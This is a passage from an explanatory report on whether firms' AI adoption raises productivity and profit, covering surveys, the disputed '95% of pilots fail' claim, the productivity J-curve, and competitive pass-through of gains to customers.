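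The short time people spend using AI also suggests a small gain. American employees use it for 1.8 hours a week, which is 4.5% of a 40-hour week. If AI makes those hours 15% more productive, as in the customer-support study, the firm gains about 0.7%. If people finish the same work in 40% less time, as in the writing experiment, it gains 3%. Both figures assume that the firm makes full use of the time saved. A typical gain of about 1% at the end of 2025 would therefore be unsurprising, even if the results of every experiment on tasks are right.

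Survey results also depend on how the question is asked. The survey by Baslandze and colleagues asked US executives for a number instead of a range and found a 1.8% gain for 2025. US executives in the four-country survey, who chose from ranges, reported less than 0.3% over three years. Ranges may lead people with a small gain to choose "no effect", or a request for a number may lead people who have no idea to guess. Employees in the four-country study were more positive than executives about the past three years, but few employees know their company's sales per worker.

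An AI tool can pay for itself even if the productivity gain is too small to notice. If the example firm buys every employee a chatbot subscription at $20 a month, it spends $96,000 a year. Its wage bill is $40 million, so a 1% gain would save it $400,000 if it cut staff to match. Even the 0.4% average gain for AI users would save $160,000, though training could use up the $64,000 left after subscriptions. But if nobody leaves and sales don't grow, the firm loses the $96,000. A gain of this size also would not pay for a system that cost millions to develop.

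### The claim that 95% of pilots return nothing

The most famous figure in this debate, though one of the weakest, is that about 5% of companies' AI pilots had led to rapid revenue growth, while most had little or no measurable effect on profit. Estrada (2025) reported it in the magazine *Fortune* in August 2025. Technology shares fell sharply that week, and Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, describes the finding as one of the supposed reasons.

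The 95% figure comes from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025). NANDA is a project at the MIT Media Lab that develops technical standards for networks of AI agents. Its researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects. They concluded that "95% of organizations are getting zero return".

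In the study's own data, however, 60% of organisations had evaluated AI tools designed for a specific business task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into regular use. Wiblin (2026) points out that 80% had therefore never run such a pilot. Among those that had, a quarter succeeded.

The definition of success was also demanding, since users or executives had to say that the tool had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. Werbach, in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* (2025), objects that a tool can fall short of this and still bring some return. He found no other support for the 95% figure in the document.

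The figure also leaves out general-purpose chatbots, which nearly 40% of the organisations had deployed. MIT NANDA excluded them because they mainly improve individual productivity, not profit. Wiblin finds this exclusion strange, since a competently run company should be able to turn more productive staff into more profit, though the Danish data suggest that this does not happen automatically.

The sample is too small to give a precise percentage. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them. With three successes out of 52, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 16%, and that assumes a random sample, which this was not. MIT NANDA calls the figures only "directionally accurate". Estrada reported 150 interviews, which made the evidence look stronger than it was.

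MIT NANDA also had a stake in the findings. It recommends AI agents that remember and learn as the remedy for failed projects, and it names its own technology as part of the solution. According to Wiblin, all four authors were developing or selling agent systems. Kahn sees no sign that they skewed the results but advises readers to consider the source.

If three out of four pilots do fail, that is not necessarily a bad result. Kahn cites a 2023 finding by the consultancy Capgemini that 88% of AI pilots never reached production. Companies run pilots partly to find out which ideas to drop, and one success can pay for several cheap failures. Judging the investment requires knowing what the pilots cost and what the successful ones earned, and MIT NANDA gives neither figure for its sample as a whole.

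### Other surveys of returns

Surveys published in 2026 give results from 3% to 80%, largely because they use different thresholds for success. Stoller (2026), in *Why HR may be the bottleneck and the fix*, cites the AI-Driven Enterprise (AIDE) Institute's count of corporate AI projects. TechRadar's *Well it's about time* covers the August survey by the consultancy McKinsey. *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) comes from a research centre at the Wharton business school and the market research firm GBK Collective. Microsoft (2026) surveyed Irish organisations with Trinity College Dublin.

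| Survey | Who or what it covers | What counts as success | Share that succeeded | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE Institute, in Stoller | Nearly 17,000 AI projects at S&P 500 companies | The project reports a financial result, such as savings or new revenue | 3% | Its head urges firms to redesign work around AI agents |
| McKinsey, in TechRadar | Large and smaller organisations | At least 5% of operating profit linked to AI | 6% | Sells advice on AI |
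| Microsoft | Irish organisations that invest in AI | "Significant" productivity gains | 18% of small and medium-sized firms, 8% of large ones | Sells AI |
| Wharton and GBK Collective | 1,416 leaders and employees of large US companies | Leaders consider the return positive | 80%, including 28% "strongly positive" | GBK sells market research |

The AIDE Institute's 3% amounts to about 500 projects, or roughly one for each company in the index. The other 97% have no reported financial result, but they did not necessarily fail, because companies have little reason to publish what an internal project saved. It is hard to tell whether 3% is low without the same count for ordinary software projects.

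Most of the benefits that companies reported were time savings, and the financial ones came from specific tasks. The pizza chain Domino's used to pay consultants thousands of dollars a month to track competitors' prices. It now spends $20 to $30 a week on AI agents, according to Brainbase Labs, the company that runs them. MIT NANDA likewise found some of the clearest savings in outsourcing contracts and agency fees. These savings are easy to prove because the company no longer receives a bill. Savings in staff time are rarely as clear, so counts of financial results probably miss some real improvements.

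The claim that 94% of companies get no significant value from AI comes from McKinsey's survey, and the 94% is everyone outside the 6%. With chatbot subscriptions and a 1% productivity gain, the example firm would earn about $300,000 a year after paying for the subscriptions, more than three times their cost. It would still be among the 94%, because 5% of its operating profit is $500,000.

The share of all respondents reaching the profit mark stayed flat over the year, which is better evidence for the sceptics than the size of that share. Over the same period, the share of organisations with revenue above $1 billion that were expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40%, although large profits may take more than a year to appear. Among respondents, 80% reported better individual productivity, and 20% had cut back their use of AI because of its running costs.

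Microsoft has an incentive to report good news, which makes its low figures more credible. They also seem inconsistent with the European data, in which large firms gained most. A "significant" gain may be easier to see in a small company, where the manager knows everyone's work.

The Wharton and GBK survey is far more positive, but its respondents were leaders judging investments that many of them had presumably approved. Leaders were also more positive than their staff on other questions. For example, 78% thought that employees received adequate AI training, compared with 56% of entry-level and mid-level employees. Strong returns were more common where departments measured AI against growth (35%) than where they looked only at efficiency (13%). In November, the consultancy Deloitte, which also sells advice on AI, found that some firms were finally seeing a return but still lacked insight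 into what works, according to *'The progress is real'* (Hale, 2026).

One survey can find that 80% of leaders see a positive return while another finds that 89% of executives see no effect on productivity. The Wharton and GBK survey covers large companies and asks whether AI brought in more than it cost. Yotzov and colleagues ask whether AI changed the output of the whole firm. If the example firm spends $96,000 on subscriptions and saves $160,000, its finance director could truthfully report a positive return to Wharton and "no effect" to the central bank.

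## The view that the gains come late

A firm that has seen no return on its AI spending may have wasted the money, or it may be too early to tell. Before a new technology is much use, a company has to organize its data, train people and change how work passes between them. Accountants record nearly all of this as ordinary cost rather than as investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, modelled how this distorts productivity statistics. Measured growth is too low in a technology's early years and too high later, so measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

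The theory could explain why gains are large in experiments on tasks even though many executives see no effect. But people can also use it to excuse almost any disappointing result, so it needs a stricter test than the other views.

### How building an asset can look like a loss

In simplified form, the correction adds something to both output and inputs:

true productivity = (recorded output + new intangible assets) / (recorded inputs + use of existing intangible assets).

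An intangible asset is a lasting, non-physical thing that helps a firm produce, such as a trained workforce or a better procedure. Standard accounts don't count these assets as output when a firm builds them or as inputs when it uses them. Measured total factor productivity is therefore too low while the firm is building the assets, when the missing output matters more, and too high once it is using them, when the missing input matters more. Syverson, in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), gives the example of a team that reorganises a company for AI. Accountants don't count the reorganisation as output, though they would count an office building put up by the same people.

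Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. It takes five of them off their usual work for two years to redesign its processes around AI. The five then return, and every worker produces 8% more than before.

| Year | Workers producing | Recorded output | Output per worker, compared with the start | Total gained or lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | – | – |
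| 1 | 95 | 95 | −5% | −5 |
| 2 | 95 | 95 | −5% | −10 |
| 3 | 100 | 108 | +8% | −2 |
| 4 | 100 | 108 | +8% | +6 |

For two years the firm sells 5% less with the same payroll. But if we value the redesign at what the five workers would otherwise have produced, true output is still 100 and true productivity has not changed. In year 3, recorded output per worker rises by 13.7%, from 95 to 108, although the true rise is 8%.

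In year 3, official TFP now overstates growth. The redesign, which cost ten units of output, is a capital asset, like a machine. If it becomes obsolete after five years and the owners want a 10% return, it costs about three units in year 3, two for depreciation and one for the return. A full account would credit three of the eight extra units to the earlier investment, leaving TFP growth of about 5% instead of the official 8%.

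The firm recovers its outlay three months into year 4. Its output over the first three years falls by an average of 0.7%, which is close to no effect. Executives in the four-country survey were also asked about a three-year period.

The firm comes out ahead in this example only because the gain is large. If the redesign raised output by 2% instead of 8%, the firm would need five years to recover the ten units. By then the redesign would be obsolete, so the firm would never make a net gain.

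### Electricity and computers

Earlier technologies took a long time to pay off. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity*, steam power took nearly 50 years to show up in US productivity statistics. In the first 25 years after the electric motor and the internal combustion engine arrived, productivity grew by less than 1.5% a year. The growth rate doubled in 1915 and stayed high for ten years. At first, factory owners had replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the floor to suit the work.

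In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. From 1995 to 2004, US labour productivity grew by nearly 3% a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% above the official level if the statistics had included the intangible investment that went with computer hardware and software.

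These precedents show that a technology can disappoint for decades and still succeed. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because historians write mostly about technologies that succeeded.

### Early losses in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau on *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, the closest look at a J-curve inside firms. One dataset covers about 28,500 manufacturing plants in 2021. The other follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and tracks their growth to 2021. The AI they studied is older than today's chatbots and includes cameras that detect defects and software that forecasts sales or equipment failures. About 23% of plants used some AI by 2021, but it covered only 8% of production.

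McElheran and colleagues combine each plant's or firm's answers into an index of AI use and estimate its effect in three ways. Each figure below is for a one-standard-deviation rise in the index, a typical difference in AI use.

| Method | Comparison | Estimated effect on TFP |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Plants in 2021 with similar size, capital, management and other technology | −1.3% |
| Firm fixed effects | The same firm in 2012 and 2017 | −1.9% |
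| Instrumental variable | Plants whose AI use depends on having AI expertise, about 3% of the sample | −44% |

The two smaller estimates are believable because both comparisons show a loss, even though selection would usually make AI look better than it is. The loss is modest, though, and among the 2021 plants it appears only after McElheran and colleagues control for the value of machinery and buildings. Profits at those plants show no clear difference.

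The 44% estimate needs more scrutiny. McElheran and colleagues asked plant managers what prevented or delayed their use of AI, and 12% named a lack of expertise. The study uses *not* naming it as an instrument for AI use, on the reasoning that AI expertise makes AI easier to adopt but has little other effect on how well a plant runs. Plants whose managers did not name it scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use, and their output per worker was about 6% lower. The method divides the difference in output per worker by 0.083, which multiplies it by twelve. The 44% loss in TFP comes from the same calculation with capital taken into account. The method also implies an $11 million loss of profit at the average plant, equal to its entire profit.

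If anything besides AI explains part of that 6%, the calculation multiplies that part by twelve too. For example, an ambitious manager who has tried to introduce AI may complain about a lack of experts, while a manager who has never considered AI would have no reason to. Plants whose managers don't complain could then be less productive for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as less ambitious management.

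McElheran and colleagues checked for such problems in workshops that make small custom orders and in firms with only one plant, two groups where expertise does not predict AI use. If the instrument is sound, output per worker in these groups should not depend on the manager's answer, and they found no significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval for each group is wide enough to include a 6% difference, so the check cannot rule out the other explanation.

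*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* does not present the 44% as typical. The plants behind it had less of their information in digital form and were less likely to share a site with headquarters, so AI may have been unusually hard for them to use. A loss of 1 to 2% is a better guide to the average manufacturer. The abstract of an earlier version claimed "causal evidence" of a J-curve, but by December 2025 the paper no longer treated the instrument as giving a definitive causal estimate.

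#### Who loses, and when they recover

Estimates from data for 2012 to 2017 imply a gain for firms younger than about 13 years and a loss for older ones. Firms trying to enter new markets or develop new products also lost less than others.

McElheran and colleagues think that AI disrupted routines that older plants relied on. At plants more than 25 years old, heavier AI use led to fewer performance reviews involving shop-floor staff and less awareness of production targets. They attribute roughly half of the older plants' loss to the decline in such practices. This result comes from the same instrument as the 44% figure, so its size is doubtful, but the mechanism is plausible. For example, a plant that installs a system to predict breakdowns may stop holding the meeting where machine operators reported strange noises.

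More unfinished goods also piled up between stages of production, and plants bought more robots. McElheran and colleagues therefore consider the dip a real cost of disruption, not mainly a flaw in the accounts. The difference matters to owners because a stalled production line is a loss, whereas five workers who redesign a process leave something useful behind.

McElheran and colleagues cannot tell when the losses end, because they do not know what year each firm adopted AI and their data stop in 2022. But they find that firms using more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. For each additional standard deviation of AI use, employment grew by an extra 0.8%, revenue by 0.5% and revenue per worker by 0.3%.

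This looks like the upward part of the J, but it is small compared with the dip. In the earlier period, the same difference in AI use went with a 2.6% fall in sales. The extra revenue growth made up less than a fifth of that fall in four years, and at that pace a full recovery would take about two decades. The comparison is rough because the two estimates use different controls. Younger firms recovered faster, with extra revenue growth of about 1.2% for a ten-year-old firm and close to zero for a 40-year-old one.

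Even these figures may be too favourable, because they include only firms still in business in 2021. If AI helped cause some firms to fail, the survivors' growth overstates the return. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Their evidence is much better for an early loss than for a recovery.

### What finance chiefs saw in 2025 and expected for 2026

Baslandze and colleagues found the best evidence of a delay with today's tools. The executives they surveyed reported a larger productivity gain than their answers about AI's effect on revenue and headcount imply. The final version of the survey, with 734 finance chiefs, shows the same gap in their expectations for 2026.

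| Gain in output per worker from AI | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' direct answer | 1.8% | about 3% |
| Implied by revenue and headcount | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The implied gain for 2026 is the same as the gain reported directly for 2025, and Baslandze and colleagues find a close match in all four sectors they study. Revenue seems to lag the improvement in the work by about a year, as the J-curve would predict.

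But the gap between the two rows is 1.2 percentage points in both years, which is also what we would see if executives always overrated AI by the same amount. The 2026 figures are also all forecasts. Repeating the survey could help show which explanation is right. If the implied gain for 2026 turns out to be near 1.8%, the delay was probably real, but if it is 0.6% again, executives were probably too optimistic.

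Finance and high-skill services, such as consulting and software, show the largest gains. In 2025 the implied gain was about 0.8% in finance and smaller but still positive in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

| Sector | Implied productivity gain expected for 2026 | Jobs that executives expect AI to remove in 2026 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | over 2% | 111,000 | 74,000 to 148,000 |
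| High-skill services | over 2% | 271,000 | 99,000 to 444,000 |
| Low-skill services | positive but smaller | 62,000 | 209,000 removed to 86,000 added |
| Manufacturing and construction | positive but smaller | 58,000 | 124,000 removed to 9,000 added |

Large firms expect AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7%, while small firms expect almost no change. The expected reduction totals about 500,000 jobs, less than 0.4% of the US workforce, and three-quarters of those jobs are in the two leading sectors. The median productivity gain expected for 2026 is 2.4% at large firms and 1.6% at small ones.

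Job cuts explain little of the gain. Baslandze and colleagues compared firms by their reasons for investing in AI. Firms that considered new or better products very important expected productivity to grow 1.2 percentage points more in 2026 than firms that did not. The difference was 1.1 points for reaching and serving customers, and too small to distinguish from zero for cutting labour costs.

The result for production efficiency is the most relevant to the J-curve. In 2025, firms that bought AI mainly to produce more efficiently had gained no more than other firms, but they expected an extra 1.0 point in 2026. Producing more efficiently usually requires a firm to change how it works, unlike improving a sales pitch, so it makes sense that these gains would come later. The forecast may also reflect optimism among finance chiefs who had just approved the spending.

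Many firms have had little time to see results. *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 60% of firms had invested in AI in 2025, but more than 80% planned to in 2026. For many smaller companies, then, 2026 is the first year of AI spending.

### Which obstacles will go away with time?

Patience makes sense only if the obstacles a firm faces are likely to change. In the survey of manufacturing plants, 43% of managers named cost as a reason for not using AI or for delaying it, 28% could find no use for it, and only 9% named employees' attitudes. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, also find that a plant's earlier productivity does not predict whether it uses AI. They conclude that the main barrier is the organisation's readiness, including its digital systems and how it manages production.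 The finance chiefs whose firms had not invested in AI mainly cited immature technology, untrained staff, worries about privacy and uncertainty about what AI can do.

Some of these obstacles should shrink without any effort from the firm as AI becomes cheaper and more capable. Untrained staff will still need training. A plant that has no use for AI now may find one later, but it has no reason to assume it will.

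Firms that have already paid for AI have different problems. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) describes a private dinner at which human-resources executives discussed why their companies had gained so little. One had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the spending had achieved. Others thought they might have to redesign entire workflows. Some banks have held back because they could be liable if an AI agent used a customer's account to buy something the customer didn't want. Anthropic, which sells AI, told investors in its filing to go public that "natural resistance to change within organizations" was an obstacle to its growth.

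Several of these people stand to gain from this diagnosis. Consultants sell redesign, and AI companies have reason to blame their customers' habits rather than their own products. Still, the account fits the evidence from software companies, where AI sped up coding but the code then waited for review.

A firm may also have to wait for progress that it cannot make on its own. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, studied Chinese listed companies from 2016 to 2022. They measured how far each technical field had absorbed AI by counting how often its patents also fell into AI categories. Firms with strong AI capabilities gained more in productivity when their fields had absorbed more AI, and gained little when their fields had absorbed little. Fields absorbed more AI mainly because of academic research, not because companies changed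 their strategy.

In drug discovery, early AI projects at pharmaceutical companies often failed because biomedical data were scattered or inaccessible, and no single company could fix that. Once large biological databases existed, similar projects began to succeed. A company that starts too early in such a field can run its projects well and still lose money, while a rival that waits five years avoids most of the cost. This kind of delay is a reason to postpone the investment rather than persist with it.

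### Does rented AI need as much redesign?

Factories in 1915 and offices in 1995 had to buy machines, but most firms today subscribe to AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues call this "renting intangible capital from upstream providers" in *AI, productivity, and work*. Capital deepening, or an increase in capital per worker, accounts for about 15% of the finance chiefs' gain, compared with roughly half of the gain in the computer boom of the 1990s. The median small firm planned to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median large firm planned to spend $258. By comparison, a $20-a-month chatbot subscription costs $240 a year per person.

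Renting an AI tool probably shortens the delay before gains appear. The supplier improves the model at its own expense, and the customer can cancel if the tool proves useless. In the experiment by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, customer-support agents became faster with an AI assistant without their employer reorganizing the company around it.

But a firm that subscribes to an AI model still has to adapt its own records, procedures and habits. Similarly, many factories that bought their electricity from a power company still had to rearrange their machines. The American plants that used more AI also spent more on rented cloud computing, though not on their own computers, and they still had an early loss.

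Redesigning work can cost far more than the AI. In the worked example, if the average worker earns $100,000, the five people on the redesign cost $500,000 a year in wages, while subscriptions for all 100 workers would cost $26,000 to $36,000 at the median rates. The redesign is 14 to 19 times as expensive, and executives may leave it out when they report their AI spending because it appears in the accounts as ordinary pay.

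Some firms may be making such an investment unnoticed. But a company that spends $30,000 on AI is unlikely to spend half a million dollars reorganising itself around it. The typical firm has probably not entered the dip. It has bought a modest tool, and any gain should be small and come fairly soon. The J-curve better describes the minority of firms that are changing how they work, and only those firms can reasonably ask their shareholders to wait for returns.

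### Has the upturn begun?

US labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. If the faster rate continued for ten years, income per person would be about 7% higher than at the 2010s rate. In the Economic Innovation Group paper, Syverson doubts that AI started the acceleration, which began before the launch of ChatGPT, when AI investment was still small. He thinks AI may be contributing by now.

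If AI is behind the upturn in productivity growth, productivity should have accelerated most in the sectors that use AI most. Syverson finds such a pattern, but it is weak enough that it could be due to chance. The relationship is more than twice as strong without retail, which uses little AI and improved a great deal, though he warns against dropping a sector simply because it doesn't fit. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) reaches a similar result with industry data. Industries that adopted more AI had faster productivity growth, but adoption explains little of the national upturn, most of which comes from a small group of industries.

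### What would count against the view

Syverson writes that slow measured growth would not show that AI was failing, even if AI were in wide use. He and his co-authors found that, with earlier technologies, official figures could understate productivity for well over a decade. He is right about the accounting, but a chief executive who used the same argument to defend an AI budget could not be proved wrong before the mid-2030s.

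The view that the gains come late can be tested only if it comes with a date. In January, the World Economic Forum (2026) quoted one expert who expected most of the productivity gains within three to five years, so by 2031 at the latest. Some firms adopted generative AI in 2023 and reorganised their work around it. If by 2031 they neither produce more per worker nor earn more than similar firms that did not, the view will have been wrong about this generation of AI.

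Results from older kinds of AI are mixed. At US public companies, the gains built up over several years, as the theory predicts. US manufacturers recovered only part of their early loss. At Irish firms, the gains arrived late and then faded, which fits the theory only if their competitors caught up.

The theory also implies that the later gains depend on redesigning work. Firms that put staff time into redesign should lose more at first, then overtake firms that bought the same tools and changed nothing. If the two groups end up level, the redesign was a waste. To test this, researchers would have to record the hours spent on redesign separately from the hours spent checking AI output. Staff have to repeat the checking every year, so it builds no asset and cannot explain a later rise. Researchers would also have to count the firms that closed in the meantime.

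## The view that competition passes the gains to customers and suppliers

A firm can use AI well, wait for the results and still earn no more than before, because its competitors have done the same and they have all cut their prices. On this view, AI creates plenty of value, but the firms that adopt it keep little of it. Most goes to their customers, and some goes to the companies that sell AI and computing power.

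Management consultants have made the argument prominently. McKinsey's *Where AI will create value* argues that competition erodes productivity gains, so they rarely raise an industry's total profit and mainly keep a company from falling behind. In *Who Will Win as AI Rewrites Competitive Advantage?*, published by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Nielsen, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026) expect the split of gains between owners and customers to differ sharply from sector to sector. The consultancy Bain estimates that AI will put $4.7 trillion of profits at stake worldwide between 2025 and 2035. Only $1.1 trillion of this is productivity gains that companies keep, while $2.2 trillion comes from new products and $1.3 trillion moves from one company to another. Bain doesn't estimate customers' gains, so its figures can't show what share of the total customers receive.

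All three firms conclude that cutting costs with AI is not enough, and they have an interest in saying so because they sell strategy advice. But their reasoning is ordinary economics. Smith (2025), in *Who will actually profit from the AI boom?*, applies it to AI companies, which also compete with one another, limiting what they can charge.

### How much of a saving reaches the customer

Economists often describe competition among a few firms with a model that goes back to Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1838. Suppose n equal firms sell the same product at a cost of c per unit. Each decides how much to produce, taking the others' output as given. The price P falls as total output Q rises:

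P = a − bQ.

A firm that produces q units earns (P − c) × q. It expands until one more unit would add nothing to its profit, which happens when P − c = bq. Since the firms are equal, Q = nq, and the price works out as

P = (a + nc) / (n + 1).

If AI cuts unit costs by D at each of n firms, the price falls by nD/(n + 1). A monopolist passes on half of the saving, because the lower cost makes extra sales worthwhile and it has to cut its price to get them. When there are many firms, they pass on nearly all of the saving.

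| Number of firms | Share of the unit saving passed on in the price | Customers' share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 83% | 71% |
| 10 | 91% | 83% |
| 50 | 98% | 96% |

Before subtracting the cost of the AI, customers receive n/(n + 2) of the total gain. This share is smaller than the pass-through because the lower price also increases sales, and the firms earn a profit on those extra sales.

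The number of firms in a market is only a rough guide to how much of a cost saving reaches customers. Two firms that sell identical products and compete directly on price may pass on the whole saving, and with some demand curves even a monopolist can cut its price by more than the saving.

The formula applies to savings in the cost of producing one more unit. If AI halves the cost of the legal department, the most profitable price stays the same, and the firm keeps the money until the higher profit attracts new competitors. The formula also assumes that every firm saves. If only one does, the price falls by only D/(n + 1).

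### Two firms and one AI tool

Take two firms with a = 100, b = 1 and c = 40. An AI tool would save either of them 6 per unit.

| | Neither uses AI | Only firm 1 uses AI | Both use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 60 | 58 | 56 |
| Output of firm 1 / firm 2 | 20 / 20 | 24 / 18 | 22 / 22 |
| Profit of firm 1 / firm 2, before paying for AI | 400 / 400 | 576 / 324 | 484 / 484 |
| Customers' gain | – | 82 | 168 |

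The first firm to adopt raises its profit by 176, while its rival's profit falls to 324. The rival can raise its profit to 484 by buying the same tool, which would cut the first firm's gain to 84.

Suppose the tool costs each firm 120 a year. Adopting is still the right decision whatever the other firm does. A firm that adopts earns 456 instead of 400 if its rival doesn't adopt, and 364 instead of 324 if its rival does. But when both adopt, each earns less than the 400 it earned before AI existed. The same happens at any cost between 84 and 160. A finance director who compares this year's profit with last year's will see it down by 36 and may call the investment a failure, even though the firm would be earning only 324 if its rival alone had adopted.

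The incentive to adopt first is stronger when a firm has more competitors. With ten firms and the same demand and costs, a lone adopter's profit rises from about 30 to 119. Once all ten have the tool, each earns 36.

Evidence from early adopters can therefore be a poor guide for other firms. In the duopoly, a lone adopter earns 252 more than its rival, but 76 of that is profit the rival has lost. The online retail experiments described earlier are similarly limited because Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran them on a single platform and held prices constant. The results are good evidence of what AI did for that platform, but competing platforms may since have added similar tools.

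How long the lead lasts matters as much as its size. Nielsen and colleagues expect competitors to catch up on the underlying technology within two to three years. If the AI tool in the example were a one-off project costing 400, and the rival followed after two years, the first firm would recover its money in about two years and seven months. If the rival followed at once, the first firm would need nearly five years.

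### What happened with computers and earlier inventions

Computers are the closest precedent for AI. As the first section described, Hitt and Brynjolfsson found that computers raised output and benefited customers without a clear effect on profit. *Productivity without Profit?* (Hitt and Brynjolfsson, 1996) reports the same result for 370 large firms.

The earlier version reports that an extra dollar of computer equipment added about 87 cents a year to a firm's output, before subtracting the cost of the equipment. Shareholders of firms with more computers did slightly worse, but only in one of the five years. Customers gained $4.1 billion in 1990.

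The findings on profit and on customers are both weaker than they look. Hitt and Brynjolfsson calculated that if their output estimates were right, computers should have added about 0.7 percentage points to the return on assets, which averaged 7.2%. Their test was too imprecise to detect an effect of that size, so computers might still have raised the average firm's profit by about a tenth.

Hitt and Brynjolfsson inferred the benefit to customers from how much more computing firms bought as computers got cheaper, rather than from the prices customers paid. They relied on a theoretical result that competitive industries pass such benefits on to customers. *The Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare*, by Brynjolfsson alone, uses the same approach. It is a reasonable way to estimate how much value computers created, but it can't show that customers received the benefits because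 it assumes they did.

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus used data on US profits and productivity from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers. This is an average for the whole economy and depends on his model of how profits respond to innovation. It also applies to innovators, which often have patents or a head start. A firm that buys another company's AI has neither, so it might expect to keep even less. However, a small share of a very large gain can still be an excellent return if the investment cost little.

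*Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), by David Teece, argues that when competitors can easily copy an invention, the money goes to the owners of whatever scarce assets the invention needs, such as factories, distribution or a service network. The British company EMI pioneered the CT scanner but lost the market within a few years to competitors such as General Electric, which had the sales and support organisation that hospitals wanted. For AI, the scarce asset could be the adopter's own data or the supplier's chips.

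### Prices and margins since firms adopted AI

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has come closest to measuring pass-through. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) compared the quarter of industries that used AI most with the rest of the private sector. In 2022 and 2023, the AI-intensive industries' prices rose 2.3% a year, against 5.6% elsewhere. Their prices had already been rising more slowly before 2022. After allowing for this, Highfill and Samuels estimate that prices in AI-intensive industries rose about 2.3 percentage points a year less than they otherwise would have.

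Their accounts also split price growth into the contributions of different inputs. Compared with other industries, labour contributed 1.1 points less to price growth in AI-intensive industries, while capital contributed about 1.0 point more, though the capital estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The two nearly cancel, so most of the slower price growth corresponds to faster growth in total factor productivity. We would expect this if firms had become more efficient and passed on the gain.

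But the difference is too large for AI to be the main cause. Executives in four countries thought AI had raised productivity by 0.29% over three years, and firms are unlikely to cut prices by several times what they save. More likely, the difference arose because shortages and the war in Ukraine raised the prices of fuel, food and manufactured goods in those years. Most AI-intensive industries probably sell services, since materials make up only 5% of the value of their output, compared with about 25% elsewhere. Only about 11 industries counted as AI-intensive, and Highfill and Samuels do not claim that AI caused the difference.

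Capital's share of the value of output, which includes profit in these accounts, grew 0.8 points a year faster in the AI-intensive industries than in other industries, while labour's share fell by 1.1 points a year relative to the others. If AI caused any of this, owners in the AI-intensive industries also kept part of the gain.

Margins at listed companies seem to support the same conclusion. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) measured AI use by the share of a firm's job advertisements that asked for AI skills, and compared industries by how much this share had grown. A one-standard-deviation larger increase was associated with a rise in markups (the ratio of price to the cost of producing one more unit) of about 5% between 2010 and 2018, and about 4% between 2019 and 2025.

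Markups can rise even if firms pass all their savings on to customers, so a rise doesn't show that firms kept any. Suppose the two firms in the example passed on the full 6, so that the price fell from 60 to 54 as the unit cost fell from 40 to 34. They would still make 20 on each unit, but the ratio of price to cost would rise from 1.50 to 1.59. The profit margin in Case B of the first section rose for the same reason.

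Accounting may add to the effect. Firooz and colleagues estimate markups from sales and the cost of goods sold, which usually leaves out office software and the salaries of people who develop AI. A company that replaces production staff with AI engineers can therefore appear to have a higher markup without earning more.

The effect on market power also depends on whether a firm uses AI or develops it. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) finds no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted older, non-generative AI. Firms with AI patents did raise their markups faster, particularly in information technology, where firms sell AI. Firooz and colleagues found rising markups using job advertisements for AI specialists, which probably pick up many firms that develop AI, so their result may be weak evidence about firms that only subscribe to it.

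Using AI to set prices could work directly against customers. It can help a firm charge each customer closer to the most they would pay, without lowering the firm's costs. Adams, Liu and Miller (2026), in *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*, find that larger and more productive US firms are more likely to use AI to set prices, and that adopters then grow faster and become more profitable. These firms were already doing well, however, so selection may explain some of their later success.

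There is also some evidence that AI lowers prices. The economist José Carreño finds that generative AI makes it easier to start a business and lowers prices most in the fields where it is most useful, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI May Boost Consumer Benefits Through Increased Entrepreneurship and Competition*. Competition from new firms can force established firms to pass on savings they would otherwise keep.

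### Which sectors should keep more of the gain?

Nielsen and colleagues argue that how far AI can replace people's tasks, how concentrated the market is, and how well a firm can protect its data determine who gets the gain. Two other factors, how much computing the AI needs and regulatory friction, determine how fast the gain moves and how much of it leaves the sector. From these five factors, they predict that retailers will pass almost all of the gain to shoppers within a few years. In financial services, they say, shareholders have kept most of the gain so far. In pharmaceuticals, they expect both consumers and shareholders to benefit.

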